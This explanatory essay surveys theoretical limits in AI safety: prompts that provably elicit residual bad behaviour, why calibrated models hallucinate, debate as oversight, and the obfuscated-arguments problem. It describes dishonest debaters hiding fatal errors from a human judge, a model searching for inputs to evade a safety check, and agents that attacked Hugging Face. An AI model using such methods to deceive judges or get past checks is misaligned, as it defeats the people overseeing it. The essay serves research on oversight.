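*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if a language model still has a small chance of behaving badly after alignment training, some input will make the bad behaviour likely.

They treat the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊,

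where P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has received any input. The input changes the weights in the way that evidence changes a probability under Bayes' rule. Text that is much more typical of one part than of the other shifts the model towards that part. If α is above zero, enough such text can outweigh any starting value. The length required grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds a fixed amount to the length and doesn't multiply it.

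The mixture is a mild assumption, because almost any distribution can be split into two parts. But the theorem also requires the ill-behaved part to behave badly after every possible input, and the two parts to remain distinguishable however much text came before. The input must be allowed to be long enough, and nothing except the model's fixed weights may process the input or output. Nobody knows how to extract such parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins. A version of Llama 2 with alignment training changed its behaviour roughly as the theory predicted.

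Training that removed the behaviour altogether would make α zero, so the theorem would no longer apply. Limiting input length could help, since the input guaranteed to produce the behaviour gets longer as α falls. A separate program that blocks bad outputs could also help, as could a method that adjusts the model's internal activations while it runs. Generating several answers and choosing the best-behaved one is not enough within the theory, because it only increases the input length required.

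The theorem is therefore evidence of a method ceiling for training that only makes bad behaviour rarer. It doesn't show how hard the input would be to find against a particular product. It also doesn't limit how safe a system can be when its permissions prevent the model from doing much damage. Restricting permissions in this way is also the usual advice on prompt injection.

### Must language models state falsehoods?

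*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains the best-known theorem about *hallucination*, the generation of plausible falsehoods by a model. The theorem covers arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch.

The theorem assumes that the model is *calibrated*. Suppose one groups together all the statements to which the model gives about the same probability. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives to each group matches how often statements from that group occur in real text, which the theorem takes to be true. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction. The result, as *Innovation* (2026) restates it, is that

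hallucination rate ≈ p(U),

where U is the set of statements missing from the training data and p(U), the *missing mass*, is the probability that the next true statement someone writes belongs to it. The error in this approximation is at most of order K·n/|U|, where K limits the number of true statements, n is the number of training examples and |U| is the number of unseen statements. The error is small when there are vastly more false statements than true ones. If there are too many training examples relative to |U|/K, the bound becomes empty.

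Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements about people's lunches, and 2,000 of them appear only once. The share that appear once, here 20%, is a standard estimate of the missing mass. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its probability to lunch statements that aren't in the text. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so about a fifth of its statements about lunch will be wrong.

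A model could avoid this by repeating only lunches from its training text. It would not be calibrated, because it would give those lunches 100% of its probability when they make up only 80% of what people truthfully write. It would predict text less well but state no falsehoods. The theorem therefore describes a conflict between calibration and avoiding falsehoods in this setting, and a developer may prefer to avoid falsehoods.

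It also assumes that the model has to make a statement. Kalai and several colleagues reply in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model can decline to answer, but that common scoring rules discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns none. Developers who choose models by such scores will favour those that guess. If the test also deducts three points for a wrong answer, a guess that is right with probability p earns

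p − 3(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

A model that declines to answer avoids making a false statement, but it still doesn't know the answer. If the training data contains nothing about a stranger's lunch and the model cannot look it up, no method can do better than a guess from general knowledge about lunches, so this is a true ceiling. The 20% in the example is not a forecast for a commercial assistant, which may have had further training and may decline to answer or search the web.

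### Debate and the judge who cannot check everything

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to supervise systems whose work is too complex for them to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person decides who wins. In later versions, one debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the person to judge.

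Suppose one model writes a large program and a second model reviews it and reports that a function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that uses a library. They end up disputing which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program. If each claim has ten parts and the debate goes six levels deep, the full argument has a million final claims, but the judge has to examine only one.

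Debate works in theory because a false claim must have a false part, and an honest opponent can point to it. The original proof showed that a judge with limited computing power could get right answers to far harder problems than the judge could solve alone. But the proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so the opponent could always find the false part.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems under such rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

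A computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime, but if the number is the product of two large primes, no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that this is false for at least one range, but neither knows which. Whichever range the honest debater disputes, the dishonest one can divide it into ten more.

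An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. It too may have hundreds of steps, any one of which could ruin the conclusion if it were wrong, and an opponent can always say there is probably a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano had no fix. They concluded that, if the debaters have limited computing power, one can essentially trust only conclusions one could verify with that same computing power.

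### Estimating where the error lies

In 2024 Irving and two colleagues proposed a debate in which the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. This avoids obfuscation but gives up the main advantage of debate, since the full argument may be enormously long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking claims into parts but changes the opponent's job. One debater, the *prover*, divides a claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, states how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. Rewards depend on how inconsistent the estimates are with each other and, in the last round, on how far they are from the human judgment.

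Suppose the dishonest prover has divided the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator can rate the whole claim false and give each part a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, because exactly one of the ten parts is false. The prover doesn't know which part is false either, so it will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate was only ten points too low. If the prover divides that part into ten again, the next error is about one point, so obfuscation helps the prover very little.

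Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Against any dishonest prover, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can do well on average, even though neither can find the flaw. The extra computing power is modest only if each claim has few parts, because the bound on it contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion.

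The honest prover needs an additional condition. Suppose a claim is true but depends on ten steps that must all be right. A dishonest estimator can again give each step a 90% chance and say that exactly one is wrong, and the honest prover can show only that one estimate is ten points off. The judge would see the same thing with an obfuscated argument, so the protocol rejects both arguments.

The *stability* condition excludes such cases. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of being wrong. An argument with ten essential steps has ρ = 10, and one with a hundred has ρ = 100. By contrast, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most of them did. To deny the claim, the estimator must hold that at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. The prover can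 then show an error of about 25 percentage points, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

A small ρ also makes training practical. With d levels of argument, developers need about ρ^d debates before the rewards give a useful signal. For three levels, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10. If each claim has ten parts, disputing parts at random would also take about 1,000 debates, so the new protocol doesn't help when every step of an argument is essential.

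Without stability, the method wrongly rejects some true claims, but the guarantee against dishonest provers still holds. It may reject many mathematical proofs, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the new protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They don't know whether another protocol could work without stability. They also assume the human answers in the last round are correct, so systematic human errors remain a problem.

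The first version of their proof relied on a faulty definition of stability, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments to later work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes some evidence from earlier experiments that debate helps certain limited language models judge other models' answers, but those experiments did not test this protocol. In theory, then, the barrier Barnes and Christiano found was specific to the older form of debate, at least for stable arguments. Experiments are still needed to find out whether real disputes can be put into stable form, and whether training would find the strategies that exist according to the proof.

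### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem about checking programs and the one about rare behaviour rule out guarantees. Each proves that some program or input defeats the method, but not how common such cases are. Under Rice's theorem, a checker that wrongly approves one program in a billion counts as a failure, and so does one that is wrong half the time.

Pérez-Acle measured the difference with 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. He ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if nothing bad had happened. With 8 steps, this test missed 30% of the unsafe programs in the longest group. With 16 steps it missed 2.9%, with 32 steps 0.2%, and with 128 steps it missed none of any length. Whatever number of steps is chosen, a longer program can behave safely until the test ends and then do something bad, but the random programs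 seldom delayed their bad behaviour for long.

He got the opposite result with programs written to defeat a particular checker. Each program ran the checker on its own code and then did the reverse of what the checker predicted. Seven checkers that took less time than running the program were wrong about the programs written to defeat them at every time limit he tried. Only the checker that ran the program for the full time was always right.

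The worst case matters most when someone is searching for it, as an attacker does by trying thousands of inputs, and as a capable model might do to get past a safety check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined vulnerabilities that the tests of their environment had not covered. Random programs are a poor guide to what such agents would write, just as a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to its accuracy on altered ones.

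The hallucination theorem, by contrast, gives an average rate, so it describes typical behaviour where its assumptions hold. Obfuscated arguments were a theoretical worst case that depended on the debaters' limited computing power, and researchers had raised the possibility years before the experiments. When people held debates, dishonest debaters produced such arguments frequently. Nobody could have learned this from the proof or its assumptions alone.
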